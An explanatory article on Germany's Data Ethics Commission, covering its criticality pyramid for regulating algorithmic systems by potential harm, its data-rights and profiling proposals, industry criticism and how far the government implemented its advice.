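# Germany's Data Ethics Commission and its criticality pyramid for algorithms

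## What was the Data Ethics Commission, and what was it asked to do?

The Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission, DEK) was a panel of 16 experts that advised Germany's federal government on data, algorithms and artificial intelligence. The government appointed it on 18 July 2018. The panel finished its work on 23 October 2019, when it handed over its final report, the Opinion, which has 240 pages and 75 numbered recommendations.

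The Data Ethics Commission (DEK) is best known for the "criticality pyramid", which sorts algorithmic systems into five levels by the harm they could do, from no special rules at the bottom to a ban at the top. The pyramid came out eighteen months before the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, which also sorts systems by risk. This is probably the main reason people outside Germany still look up the DEK. In *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold*, published in *Fortune* the day after the handover, Meyer (2019) wrote that Berlin was the place to look for the likely shape of AI rules worldwide.

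### Origin and mandate

The Data Ethics Commission came out of coalition talks in early 2018, when the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) agreed to govern together. Their coalition agreement promised a commission that would deliver a framework for data policy, algorithms, AI and "digital innovation" within one year. The Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission* page has an English version of the passage. The parties hoped that settling ethical questions would "add impetus to the process of digital evolution" and help resolve social conflicts over data. They wanted ethics partly to speed up digital change, but the panel ended up asking for a lot of regulation.

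The interior ministry and the ministry of justice and consumer protection shared responsibility for the commission. They ran its secretariat, hosted its meetings and, in June 2018, set out the government's key questions in three groups: algorithm-based forecasts and decisions, AI, and data. The commission was to develop ethical guidelines for protecting the individual, preserving social cohesion and securing prosperity, and to recommend ways of putting the guidelines into practice and supervising them. It wrote its report independently, although the two ministries had also led the selection of its members.

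One year was very little time for this. Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner and a member from January 2019, said in a lecture near Bonn shortly after the handover that the questions would have kept the panel busy for five to ten years (Kelber 2019, *Alle meine Daten*).

The two ministers who welcomed the commission's members in September 2018 had somewhat different ideas of its job. Horst Seehofer, the interior minister, quoted Blaise Pascal as saying that all the good principles already exist and people need only apply them. Katarina Barley, the justice minister, wanted clear rules and said that machines that assess people must be open to review. Both statements appear in the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Data Ethics Commission goes to work* (2018). The commission's eventual answer drew in part on both views.

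### Members and working method

Christiane Woopen and Christiane Wendehorst chaired the panel as co-spokespersons. Woopen was professor of medical ethics at the University of Cologne, where she directed a centre for the ethics, law and economics of health. Since 2017 she had also chaired the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. Wendehorst was professor of civil law at the University of Vienna and president of the European Law Institute. She specialised in private law and data law, including the question of who may use data that several parties have helped to produce. At the opening meeting, Woopen named dignity, freedom, justice and solidarity as the standards for new technology. Wendehorst said Europe needed both ethical standards and the regulatory and technical means to enforce them.

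Besides Wendehorst, the law professors on the commission were Dirk Heckmann, Mario Martini, Rolf Schwartmann and Thomas Wischmeyer. Judith Simon taught ethics in information technology, and Johanna Haberer came from theology and media studies. Wolfgang Wahlster led the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, Sabine Sachweh was a software engineer, and Christin Schäfer ran a data science firm. Paul Nemitz was an adviser in the European Commission's justice directorate. Marit Hansen, a computer scientist, was data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein.

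The remaining three seats belonged to institutions, which could send different people as needed. The institutions were the Federation of German Industries (BDI), under its president Dieter Kempf; the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), under Klaus Müller; and the office of the federal data protection commissioner, which Andrea Voßhoff held until Kelber succeeded her.

Hansen described the work from the inside in *Wer verantwortet Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2020), published in FIfF-Kommunikation, a journal of socially engaged computer scientists. She observed that few members had thorough training in ethics, despite the panel's name. Lawyers were the largest group, which she thought consistent with the mandate, and clearly fewer members worked mainly on information technology. She considered the mix important because the same word can mean quite different things to a lawyer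 and a programmer. Such groups need time at the start to get used to one another, and the DEK had to fit this phase, which can't be shortened at will, into the year.

The members met every month for at least two days, normally in private. In February 2019 they held a public conference on self-determination in the age of AI, and in May a public round table with guests from Germany and abroad. They also heard outside experts and exchanged views with other bodies, including the Bundestag's inquiry into AI. In July they held a retreat of several days to work through draft recommendations. The work was unpaid and came on top of their regular jobs. Hansen was relieved when it ended and suspected that many of her colleagues were too.

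According to her, the panel agreed quickly on abstract statements, as people usually do on ethical principles. Members disagreed once they looked at particulars, so they worked through concrete scenarios to have something definite to argue about. Kelber recalled that some argued for the freedom of medical research and others for protecting patient data, and that supporters of digital business faced defenders of employees. He also recalled a businesslike tone and a willingness to compromise.

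All members adopted the Opinion's 75 recommendations by consensus. This gives the Opinion some weight, since the industry federation and the consumer federation do not often agree on regulation. The need for consensus may also have made the recommendations less definite. In quite a few of them, the commission asks the government only to "consider" or "examine" a measure, which is wording that people who still disagree can accept. The Opinion contains no draft legislation.

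The co-chairs presented the Opinion in Berlin to the new justice minister, Christine Lambrecht, and to Günter Krings of the interior ministry. According to the University of Cologne's announcement, the discussion that day also included Roberto Viola, who headed the European Commission's department for digital policy, and the director of the EU's fundamental rights agency. Including EU officials made sense because, as Hansen pointed out, the federal government could not carry out all of the Opinion it had commissioned, since some proposals fell to the German states or to Brussels.

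### An early recommendation on the AI strategy

The DEK gave its first advice a year before the Opinion. In July 2018 the German Federal Government had published the outline of a national AI strategy, in which it promised to take up the DEK's recommendations when drafting and carrying out the strategy. The strategy was due by the end of November and the DEK did not meet until September, so it had little time. In October it published a short recommendation asking the government to add two aims to the strategy: to uphold ethical and legal principles throughout the development and use of AI, and to strengthen people's ability, as individuals and as a society, to understand the information society and think critically about it. The second aim reappeared a year later among the guiding motifs of the Opinion.

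On 5 November the government confirmed to parliament that the recommendation was public, in an answer printed in the Bundestag's *Erarbeitung einer KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (2018). The DEK was not closely connected to the drafting, though. The ministries of research, economics and labour jointly produced the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), and neither of the two ministries responsible for the DEK was among them.

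A slightly earlier German panel, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, had a narrower task. The transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed it in 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. It had 14 members, according to Traffic Technology Today, and they came from a range of fields similar to the DEK's: law, engineering, philosophy, theology and consumer protection. In June 2017 they presented 20 guidelines, which acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017) describes. On 23 August the cabinet adopted an action plan to implement them, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The subject surely helped the panel work quickly, because it reported to one minister on one technology that all its members could picture, while the DEK had to find principles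 that would apply to both vending machines and autonomous weapons.

### The principles and the two perspectives

The Opinion starts from seven principles. The first is human dignity, which the Data Ethics Commission took to rule out total digital monitoring of a person and humiliation through deception, manipulation or exclusion. Self-determination includes a person's say over information about themselves, which German constitutional law already protects as a fundamental right. Privacy protects freedom and the integrity of personal identity, for instance against the wholesale evaluation of intimate data. The Commission read security broadly, to include emotional and physical safety, the resilience of systems against attack, and environmental protection. Under democracy, it listed both new forms of political participation and the dangers of manipulation and radicalisation. Justice and solidarity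 call for fair access and a fair distribution of benefits at a time when data and technology concentrate power. The last principle, sustainability, is economic and social as well as ecological.

None of these is new, and the panel did not claim otherwise. It held that digital technologies have not altered the basic values of the German constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so Pascal, as Seehofer cited him, was partly right. But new situations change how those values weigh against one another, so somebody has to weigh them again.

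The members departed from the government's list of questions. They saw no good reason to treat AI as a separate topic, because they considered it one of many kinds of algorithmic system, with much the same ethical and legal problems as the rest. Kelber said the ethical questions arise just as much with "classical" algorithms. For example, an applicant rejected by a bank is no better off if the decision came from a fixed formula rather than a neural network.

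The DEK used the term "algorithmic system" to mean all the technology involved, together with the people and organisational routines around it. Hansen gives the example of a spam filter. Hardly anyone understands how theirs works, but it is still reasonable to use one because it moves suspicious messages into a folder that the user can check from time to time. The risk therefore depends on the folder and the habit of checking it as well as on the algorithm. If the filter permanently deleted messages instead, the system would be more dangerous even with the same code.

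The panel organized the three groups of questions under two headings, the data perspective and the algorithms perspective. Of its 75 recommendations, 35 fall under data and 40 under algorithms.

The data perspective concerns where data come from and how their use affects the people involved, especially those the data describe. Much of the relevant law already existed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, governs the use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. It gives that person rights against whoever uses the data, such as the right to see the data, have them corrected and, in some cases, have them erased. These rights apply only to personal data.

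The algorithms perspective starts instead with the system and its effects. The DEK needed it because a system can wrong people without using any personal data. For example, a delivery company might let software set its service area from sales totals for each district. The totals describe no individual, but residents of a poor district may still lose the service, and they have no record about themselves to inspect or correct. The panel pointed out that the data in a system may have no connection with the people the system affects. Kelber added that the interests at stake go well beyond data protection to include health, the freedom to pursue an occupation and equal treatment, and he mentioned care robots and automated hiring.

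The algorithms perspective alone would not have been enough either, because a company that sells a list of patients has wronged them before any algorithm decides anything. The DEK therefore described two complementary ethical discussions that will typically lead to different laws.

In 2019, the case for regulating algorithms by law was less obvious than it may seem now. Companies, associations and public bodies were publishing many ethical guidelines for algorithms. Veronika Thiel, writing in the same issue of FIfF-Kommunikation as Hansen, had found 109 examples from 95 organisations for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, and she complained of much talk and little practice. The DEK accepted that ethics and law are different and that not everything of ethical importance belongs in a statute, but it held that ethical principles cannot replace regulation. Where fundamental rights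 are seriously at stake, it argued, the elected legislature has to make the central decisions. This is a good argument against relying on even excellent company codes, because nobody elected the people who write them to make those decisions. The panel also argued that citizens and companies need binding rules before they can trust the digital transformation, which is plausible, though it offered less support for this claim.

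The members also warned that laws that try to settle every detail could stifle progress and create so much red tape that German companies fall behind international competitors. Both concerns are to be expected from a panel that included the industry federation and the consumer federation. The DEK wanted legislation to work together with technical standards, industry rules under state supervision, voluntary commitments, and the design of the technology itself. The strictness of the rules for a given system would depend on how much harm it could do.

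## How does the criticality pyramid rate a system, and what follows from each level?

The DEK called a system's potential for harm its "criticality". It made the base of the pyramid broad because it thought a large share of systems could do little or no harm. In *Datenethikkommission revisited*, the slides of a talk she gave more than four years later, Wendehorst (2024) still stressed the "large green zone" at the bottom.

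### From a system to a level

The Data Ethics Commission wanted assessors to rate more than the code by considering everyone involved and every stage, from the choice of training data to the setting in which the system runs and any later corrections.

Criticality combines the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood. Severity depends on the rights and interests at stake, such as life, physical integrity, privacy and protection from discrimination. It also depends on how badly individuals could suffer (including harm that is hard to express in money), how many people the system affects, and how large the total damage could be. The DEK counted harm to society separately because it can go well beyond the sum of the individual harms. For example, a slanted news feed before an election might seriously damage the country even if it barely harms each reader.

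Likelihood depends on the algorithm's role in the decision, the complexity of the decision, its effects, and whether anyone can reverse them. The rating may also change if the state runs the system rather than a private company, or if the company has a lot of market power, presumably because people can't easily go elsewhere.

The DEK distinguished three kinds of decision by the role the algorithm plays. For a bank loan, the decision is algorithm-based if a loan officer makes it using information that an algorithm supplied in part or in full. It is algorithm-driven if the officer still signs but the output leaves her little real room to decide otherwise, for instance because she has two minutes per case and must justify every departure from the score. It is algorithm-determined if the system rejects the application without anyone looking at the individual case.

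Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions without meaningful human involvement. The DEK pointed out that an algorithm can have almost as much influence when a human formally decides, and it wanted to protect people in those cases too. It also wanted to replace the article's general prohibition with more flexible, risk-based rules. Extending the protection makes sense, but it makes systems harder to rate. Whether a decision is algorithm-based or algorithm-driven depends on staffing, targets and office habits, none of which an inspector will find in the software.

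In 2019, Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig proposed sorting automated decision systems into five regulatory classes, from no requirements to a ban. The DEK built on their model, according to *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, a white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel from the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme. Krafft and Zweig classified systems by the potential damage to individuals and society, and by the chance of repairing the damage or getting a new assessment after a wrong decision. The DEK kept the five classes but made reversibility one of several factors in the likelihood of harm. This seems a little odd, since a wrong bill that the company can refund is a smaller harm rather than a less likely one.

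Car engineers already worked this way. Heesen and colleagues note that the ISO 26262 standard for safety-related vehicle electronics has four levels, each with stricter development requirements than the one below. The DEK applied the idea to harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, which are much harder to measure than a brake failure.

### What operators would have to do

| Level | Potential for harm | Measures |
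|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Labelling, a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisors, later checks and audits |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Also, possibly, ex-ante approval |
| 4 | Serious | Also stricter transparency and, possibly, "always-on" oversight through a live interface |
| 5 | Untenable | Full or partial ban |

The Opinion's example for Level 1 is the algorithm in a drinks vending machine (Bitkom, 2020). The machine has to meet only the general quality requirements that apply to any product.

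Most of the new duties begin at Level 2. Operators would have to label their systems so that people know when and to what extent an algorithm is being used. This duty would apply at every level if people might mistake a machine for a human in an ethically problematic way. Operators would also have to publish a risk assessment, even for systems that use no personal data. It would cover risks to self-determination, privacy, bodily and personal integrity, property and equal treatment, and explain how the operator measured the quality of the data and the model. It would include error rates for particular groups, because a low average error rate can hide a high one for, say, older applicants.

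At Level 3, the DEK said that requiring an authority to license a system before use "may be justified" and that preliminary checks by an authority "would be useful". The possible requirements are much stricter at Level 4, where operators might have to publish the factors in the calculation and their relative weights, the data, and the decision-making model. Supervisors might also get a live interface to monitor the system continuously, instead of asking for documents after something has gone wrong.

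Some of the proposed duties have no fixed starting level. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. The DEK wanted to extend this right to all profiling, even if no decision follows, and later to decisions that humans make with an algorithm's help. The amount of access would depend on criticality. In certain cases the operator would also have to explain the individual decision. Journalists and researchers could get access to some information about systems that affect society as a whole. For Level 4 systems run by the state, the DEK suggested considering an unconditional right of access.

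Operators of sensitive applications would have to log the runs of software that may cause lasting harm. Companies and public authorities with critical systems would have to appoint a contact person for regulators, much as many companies already have a data protection officer. The DEK also thought a "comply or explain" code of conduct was worth considering. An independent commission with equal representation would write the code, and operators would be legally required to declare whether they follow it.

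Liability would also depend partly on criticality. The DEK rejected making highly autonomous systems legal persons that are liable for damage. It said that a bank that uses an autonomous system to check its customers' creditworthiness should be at least as liable to them as if an employee had done the check. For other cases, the DEK expected changes to product liability law and perhaps new forms of strict liability, and it wanted lawmakers to consider a system's criticality when choosing among them.

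The DEK wanted to put all this into a single EU Regulation on Algorithmic Systems (EU-ASR; EUVAS in German). The regulation would be horizontal, applying to every sector, and would contain the general rules on which systems are permissible, how to design them, what operators must disclose, what rights affected people have, and who supervises. EU and national laws would set the details for each sector, again according to criticality. Existing sectoral authorities would do most of the supervising, with technical help from a new national centre of competence.

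This regulation would have needed a clear boundary with the GDPR, which the DEK left to the drafting process. The DEK wanted a separate law because systems can do harm without personal data and because rules for algorithms may need to be more flexible than data protection law. Bitkom feared that the new law would duplicate or contradict the GDPR. It argued that the GDPR already covers all effects on people's rights and freedoms, and it wanted evidence that systems without personal data do enough harm to need a separate law. The request for evidence is fair, although the GDPR would not help residents of a poor district who lose their delivery service because of sales totals, which are not personal data.

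### An online shop changes its prices

Suppose an online shop raises prices when demand is high and lowers them when stock piles up, but charges everyone the same price at any moment. This matches the Opinion's example for Level 2, which Bitkom quotes. The DEK thought the potential for harm was mostly low but still above the threshold of relevance, for instance because of hidden discrimination. Even without personalised pricing, prices might regularly peak in the evening, when people with inflexible jobs shop. The shop would have to tell customers that software sets its prices and publish a risk assessment covering such patterns.

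Suppose the shop now sets prices by customer profile, using past purchases, address and type of phone. The pricing software may hardly change, but customers' privacy is now at risk, and discrimination becomes more likely because a profile can act as a proxy for age, income or origin. Customers will also find discrimination harder to notice, since each sees only their own price. But the typical loss is still a few euros, and the shop can refund it.

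Market power may then decide the rating, because customers can leave a small shop, while a dominant platform could overcharge millions of people who have few alternatives. On the DEK's criteria, Level 3 seems right for the platform, so an authority might have to approve the pricing system before launch. One could defend Level 2 for the small shop. In both cases, customers would have the wider right to information because the system profiles them. But another assessor could reasonably choose different levels, because the list of criteria doesn't specify how much each one counts.

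### Public authorities and media intermediaries

The DEK wanted state authorities to use the best technology available, including algorithms, but to be especially careful, because they are bound by fundamental rights and should set an example. Assessors should therefore generally treat public-sector systems as particularly sensitive and require at least a comprehensive risk assessment. In practice, this puts most of them at Level 2 or higher.

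According to the DEK, courts and parliaments may use algorithms only for peripheral tasks. This comes close to a partial ban, although the DEK did not assign it a level. In ordinary administration, by contrast, the DEK saw enormous potential for algorithms, especially in services and benefits, and wanted the legislature to allow more partly and fully automated procedures. It considered section 35a of the Administrative Procedures Act too restrictive. This section permits a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has no discretion. The DEK wanted the state to use more algorithms and to have them scrutinized more closely, which is consistent as long as the scrutiny happens.

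Authorities would still have a duty to give reasons when they automate decisions. They must generally justify each decision individually, and the DEK accepted that this may rule out systems too complex to explain. It also wanted the state to prioritize open-source software.

The DEK was wary of technology that enforces the law without exception. It saw no general ethical right to break rules, but it wanted a human to be able to override automatic enforcement in specific cases. For example, a car that can never exceed the speed limit would be a problem for a driver taking an injured person to hospital.

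Media intermediaries, such as search engines and social networks, select and rank other people's content. The DEK worried most about the few that act as gatekeepers to democracy because so much public debate passes through them. It asked the government to examine a range of measures against the risks, up to licensing. It may have asked only for an examination because licensing would give an authority some power over the channels through which people criticise the government.

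The commission was firmer in saying that gatekeepers should have to offer users, at least as an additional option, an unbiased and balanced selection of posts and information. It also said the government should consider rules for all intermediaries, including smaller ones, on explaining how they rank news, labeling social bots, and granting a right to post a reply on timelines.

In its comments on discrimination, Bitkom replied that absolute neutrality is impossible because there is so much content that every provider has to treat items unequally. It suggested that providers could let people see search results and news feeds without personalized ranking. This is easier to build than a balanced selection, and nobody has to decide what counts as balance. But a chronological feed can still be very one-sided if one side posts more.

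### Objections to the pyramid

Bitkom called the pyramid an interesting approach in principle but criticised nearly every part of it. It complained that even washing machines and vending machines would need regulation. It was wrong about vending machines, which the Opinion puts at Level 1, where no special rules apply. Bitkom had a better point when it asked whether everything more dangerous than a vending machine would need supervision. Level 1 may be large, but it is hard to tell where it ends. The German text says it covers systems with no or "low" potential for harm, while the official English summary says "zero or negligible". Yet demand-based pricing, whose potential for harm is described as "mostly low", is at Level 2.

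The Data Ethics Commission explicitly made the likelihood of harm half of the assessment, so Bitkom was mistaken when it also objected that the commission seemed to consider only potential harm and not its likelihood. The misreading is understandable, because the recommendations that set out the five levels mention only "potential for harm", and the explanation that this includes likelihood comes just before them.

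The complaint that Levels 3 and 4 are hard to tell apart is much stronger. In German, the potential harm is "regelmäßig oder deutlich" (regular or significant) at Level 3 and "erheblich" (serious or considerable) at Level 4, and few people could say with confidence which of two systems is *deutlich* and which is *erheblich*. The distinction matters because a company at Level 4 might have to publish its model and give supervisors a live connection. In Recommendation 37, the DEK left it to the legislature to develop the assessment scheme. Wendehorst later described the classification as checkable against a catalogue of criteria, but without agreed thresholds, two people can apply the criteria correctly to the same system and assign it different levels.

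Bitkom also asked whether companies would declare their own level or an authority would check it first, and what would happen to systems that keep learning. If approval covers only the version that the authority has seen, companies could in theory sell only "locked" algorithms, which no longer change. The live interface at Level 4 partly addresses this problem, but the problem remains at Level 3.

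Perhaps Bitkom's best argument was that algorithms should be compared with human decision-makers. Loan officers and recruiters also make mistakes and discriminate, so a fair assessment should compare the algorithm with what would happen without it. The criteria for severity and likelihood in the DEK's summary include no such comparison. An algorithm that replaces a worse human procedure could therefore face heavy duties that don't apply to the old procedure. A legislature could add the comparison without giving up the pyramid, but somebody would have to measure how well the humans do.

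Bitkom suggested three levels instead of five. The law would expressly permit generally uncritical uses and prohibit generally critical ones, preferably with a date for reviewing the ban. Everything in between would be legal if the company took adequate technical and organisational precautions, and companies that followed a code of conduct for their sector would be treated like the uncritical group. This scheme is simpler and would spare small firms some of the cost of risk assessments, which Bitkom thought would burden them most. But its borders are no clearer than the DEK's, and almost all the contentious uses would fall in the middle group. It is also harsher at the top in one respect, because the DEK would let companies run a system with serious potential for harm under close supervision, while Bitkom's scheme could only ban it or place it in the middle group.

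Heesen and colleagues were more sympathetic to criticality. Writing after the European Commission had proposed its own risk-based law in 2021, they considered the concept a promising way to decide which systems need rules before use. They called it a necessary but not sufficient building block for trustworthy AI. One weakness is that a single level compresses a lot of different information. Another is that harm is hard to predict. Classical hazard analysis works best when engineers know a system's design and have reliable probabilities from experience or tested models. With AI, people often suspect or fear a harm before anyone has solid knowledge of it. This is a problem for the DEK's pyramid too, because half of the rating depends on likelihood.

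Their own proposal was to judge each use individually. Assessors would ask how badly the system could harm people or other important legal interests, and how much freedom of action the individual keeps. People are in a better position if they can refuse or avoid the system. Freedom of action partly restores Krafft and Zweig's second dimension, and it is often easier to establish than a probability.

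Heesen and colleagues also wanted complaint procedures that are easy to use, quick and effective, because no rating in advance will catch everything. In Recommendation 64, the DEK similarly saw an important role for the right of competitors and consumer associations to go to court, which would let them act against unlawful systems without waiting for an authority or the people affected.

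## What did it propose on data and profiling, and what did Germany do with its advice?

The DEK's first 35 recommendations concern data. They rest on a theory about who should have a say when several people helped produce the same data.

### A say in the data, but no ownership

When the Data Ethics Commission began its work, "data ownership" was a popular idea. In 2017 the European Commission had floated a "data producer's right", which would have given somebody exclusive control of the data a machine generates. The Data Ethics Commission advised against such a right because it thought ownership would solve none of the existing problems and would create new ones. It also rejected copyright-like rights in personal data, which collecting societies might have managed for individuals as they do for musicians. Many people can use the same data at once, so the case for exclusive control is weaker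 than it is for a car or a field.

Instead, everyone who contributes to data should have some influence over what happens to them. The strength of that influence depends on five factors:

- how much the person contributed to the data, and in what way
- how strong their legitimate interest in the right is
- how strong the opposing interests of others are, taking into account possible compensation such as payment or protective measures
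- the interests of the general public
- the balance of power between the parties

A person with a strong enough claim may demand that someone stop using the data, correct them, grant access to them, or share the profits. The DEK set separate conditions for each demand, which are less strict for correcting data than for stopping their use. It would allow a share of profits only in very narrow circumstances.

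Suppose a landlord installs a heat pump in a rented house, and the pump sends temperatures, running times and error codes to the manufacturer. The landlord paid for the pump, the tenant's habits produce much of the data, and the manufacturer built the sensors and stores the results. If the data belonged to the pump's owner, the landlord could use it to work out when the tenant gets home.

Under the DEK's approach, the tenant could demand that the manufacturer stop selling data about her daily routine to advertisers, because the potential harm is considerable and she never chose the pump. If a faulty sensor suggests that somebody misused the device, the landlord could have the record corrected before he loses his warranty. He could also demand the error codes for an independent technician. The manufacturer might object that the codes reveal trade secrets, but a promise of confidentiality could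 address that, and the manufacturer has more power over him if its app is the only way to read them. The tenant would almost certainly get no share of the profit if the manufacturer improves its software with data from 100,000 pumps, because one household's contribution is tiny.

The GDPR already gives the tenant some of these rights, and the DEK regarded those rights as a standardised version of data rights for personal data. The theory therefore adds most for non-personal data and for companies, such as a supplier whose parts generate data in someone else's machine.

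The factors have no fixed weights, a weakness they share with the criticality criteria. Wendehorst used a very similar list in her later work for the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute. The Principles for Data Economy's *Data Rights* page presents this flexibility as an advantage, because countries with different legal systems can apply the factors. This is fair as advice to legislators, but a technician repairing a broken heat pump needs a definite answer.

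As a modest first legal step, the DEK wanted section 311 of the German Civil Code to mention the special relationship between a company that controls data and those in its supply chain who helped to generate them. The company would normally have to negotiate fair access with them. The DEK was more cautious about statutory access rights, which it thought should ideally be introduced sector by sector, after a full impact assessment. Bitkom supported the DEK's rejection of data ownership and also opposed any general duty on companies to share their data.

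### Protection for individuals

The DEK called some uses of data "ethically indefensible" and asked for measures against them. Its examples included total surveillance, profiling that threatens a person's integrity, the deliberate exploitation of vulnerable people, addictive design, and "dark patterns" (interfaces that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make). It also listed undemocratic election influence, practices that lock customers in, and much of the trade in personal data.

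Existing law offered many ways to stop such practices, but the DEK complained that authorities and others used them too little, especially against the largest companies. It wanted data protection authorities to have far more staff and money. It also suggested considering a single federal authority for the private sector if the German authorities could not apply the law uniformly. Bitkom welcomed better staffing and more uniform interpretation. It also agreed with acting against indefensible uses, but took the recommendation to be aimed mainly at the state. That reading is hard to reconcile with a list that includes addictive design and customer lock-in.

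The DEK wanted a much more detailed legal framework for profiling and scoring, with technical and mathematical quality requirements for the results. Bitkom preferred instead to wait for cases under the GDPR and to fill any gaps through self-regulation where possible. The GDPR had applied for less than two years when Bitkom wrote this, so waiting was not unreasonable. But people often don't know that a company has scored them, which makes them unlikely to bring the cases Bitkom wanted to wait for.

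The DEK proposed limits on personalised insurance. Some car insurers, for example, set premiums using a "black box" that records how customers drive. Insurers could not use data from intimate areas of life, and the data they did use would need a clear causal link to the risk. Hard braking would probably qualify, but late-night shopping would not, even if it correlated with accidents. The DEK also wanted to cap the price difference between personalised and ordinary tariffs, but did not specify the percentages. A cap protects people with poor scores from unaffordable premiums but reduces the reward for careful driving.

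The DEK and Bitkom clashed most directly over services that people "pay for" with their data. The DEK wanted companies to offer consumers reasonable alternatives, such as an appropriately designed paid version. Bitkom argued that requiring companies to offer a paid version would interfere disproportionately with their freedom to run a business and would affect every service financed by advertising. It added that the state would end up controlling prices, and that not everyone could afford the more private version.

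The point about affordability is valid, and it has become more relevant since November 2023, when Meta began to offer Europeans a choice between a paid subscription and personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 under the EU's Digital Markets Act because users had no equivalent service that used less of their data. A paid option is therefore not always a reasonable alternative, and the DEK had named it only as an example.

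On children, the DEK again saw a failure to enforce existing law. It wanted mandatory protective technology and safe default settings, including effective identity management, presumably so that services can tell children from adults. It did not want the technology to overburden parents or encourage them to spy on their children. Bitkom feared that making the technology compulsory would reduce companies' incentive to develop it. The legislature later took up part of the idea. Since May 2021, the Youth Protection Act has required larger platforms to take precautions for minors, and it lists safe default settings among the measures.

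The DEK wanted to encourage some uses of data as well as restrict others. It saw enormous potential in research with health data and asked for clearer, more uniform research rules and new ways for patients to consent. Bitkom agreed that the existing rules were muddled, pointing out that Bavaria's hospital law still regulated the microfilming of patient records, which hospitals had given up years before.

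To make more data available safely, the DEK also wanted standards for anonymisation. A company that met them could presume that its data were no longer personal. Identifying people in anonymised data without a narrowly defined justification would be a crime.

### Data trustees and their conflict of interest

Few people read every consent request. A data trustee could handle these requests for them, passing on their wishes to each website or deciding which researchers may use their data. The DEK used the term for services ranging from simple dashboards to comprehensive management of data and consent. The DEK wanted the government to fund research on these services, which Bitkom also welcomed.

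A data trustee needs an income. If it earns a commission whenever a company gets access to data, it makes more money by consenting than by refusing, even when refusal would be better for the user. *Datentreuhandmodelle* (2020), a German discussion paper, describes this as a principal-agent conflict, because the trustee has some freedom to decide and the people it represents cannot fully control how it uses that freedom. The paper also warns that trustees are platforms, which become more useful as they grow and may therefore gain a lot of market power.

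The DEK saw a danger that trustees might seem to act for the individual while pursuing their own financial interests or someone else's. It wanted EU rules to prevent this and to secure the functions trustees need to work, since a consent service is of little use if websites can ignore it.

### The first grades and the Bundestag's inquiry

Six months after the handover, the consumer federation vzbv began to check what had become of the advice. It was not a neutral judge, because it had a seat on the DEK and was grading recommendations that it had helped to write. It selected ten topics important to consumers and gave each between one and five stars, from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". The first round, vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020) of 29 April, produced these grades:

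| Grade | Topics |
|---|---|
| Three stars: partly implemented | Data portability and interoperability; documentation and logging |
| Two stars: hardly implemented | Profiling and automated decisions; anonymisation; data trustees; risk-based regulation; labelling |
| One star: not implemented | Individual explanations; published risk assessments; national centre of competence |

No topic got four or five stars. This is a poor result, though six months is too short to pass much legislation. vzbv graded plans as well as finished laws, and it assessed the European Commission together with the federal government. For most of the ten topics, vzbv wrote that the EU had to act, with the federal government pressing for it in the Council. The centre of competence was the clearest exception, because the federal government could have set it up alone.

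vzbv concluded that policy stayed well behind the DEK's advice. It suspected strong pressure from business, which is plausible, although the evaluation does not document it.

Meanwhile the Bundestag had its own inquiry into AI, the Enquete Commission, made up of members of parliament and outside experts. Its project groups worked on the economy, the state, health, work, mobility and the media. vzbv's *Evaluierung* (October 2020) found most of the DEK's consumer recommendations scattered across the groups' preliminary reports, but each recommendation applied only to its group's field, which left gaps in areas such as finance and online retail. The DEK had wanted one law for all sectors partly to avoid such gaps.

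The Enquete Commission presented its final report at the end of October 2020. vzbv again saw a large overlap with the DEK, for instance on transparency for consumers and quality requirements for systems. This agreement made it harder to dismiss the DEK's advice as the view of one panel, but because the two bodies had exchanged views, it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent inquiries would have been.

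### What the federal government did

In December 2020 the government updated its AI strategy and raised planned spending from €3 billion to €5 billion by 2025. It also moved a little closer to the DEK on regulation. It had originally promised only to examine how to make AI systems transparent and open to checks, but now committed to a level of transparency appropriate to the risk. vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2021) still called the plans too vague. The government had not committed to individual explanations for people affected by a decision, or to published risk assessments.

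In its Data Strategy of January 2021, the government promised to fund research and standards for anonymisation and synthetic data, which are artificial records with the same statistical properties as real ones. It also wanted to establish data trustees and supported EU rules for them. These plans matched the DEK's advice. But the strategy had no ban on identifying people in anonymised data, and no clear commitment to stricter rules for profiling and scoring. An earlier outline had included research funding for portability, the right to take one's data to another provider, but the final strategy contained no plans for it.

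The Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on the strategy on 24 February 2021. Richter (2021), in *Stellungnahme in Form von Antworten zum Fragenkatalog*, accepted the wider use of data for society's goals as a legitimate aim of data policy. The BfDI, the office of the federal data protection commissioner, regretted that the strategy barely reflected the DEK's far-reaching proposals. Kelber, who had helped write those proposals, was still commissioner. vzbv's *Rechte der Verbraucher in der datengetriebenen Gesellschaft stärken* made a similar complaint to parliament. The government wanted to examine how to limit the risks of algorithmic decisions, and vzbv replied that it should adopt the concrete measures the DEK had already proposed. The DEK had made it easier for the government to respond with a plan to examine the issue, because it had itself asked the government to "examine" quite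 a few things.

In May 2021 the Bundestag partly provided for data trustees in an act on privacy in telecommunications and online services. Section 26 lets the state recognise services that manage users' consent, for example to cookies. A recognised service must have no economic interest in the consent or the data, and must be independent of companies that do. This deals quite directly with the DEK's worry about false trustees. vzbv supported the idea in principle but had wanted the rule in the Federal Data Protection Act, where it would have covered more than electronic communications and online services.

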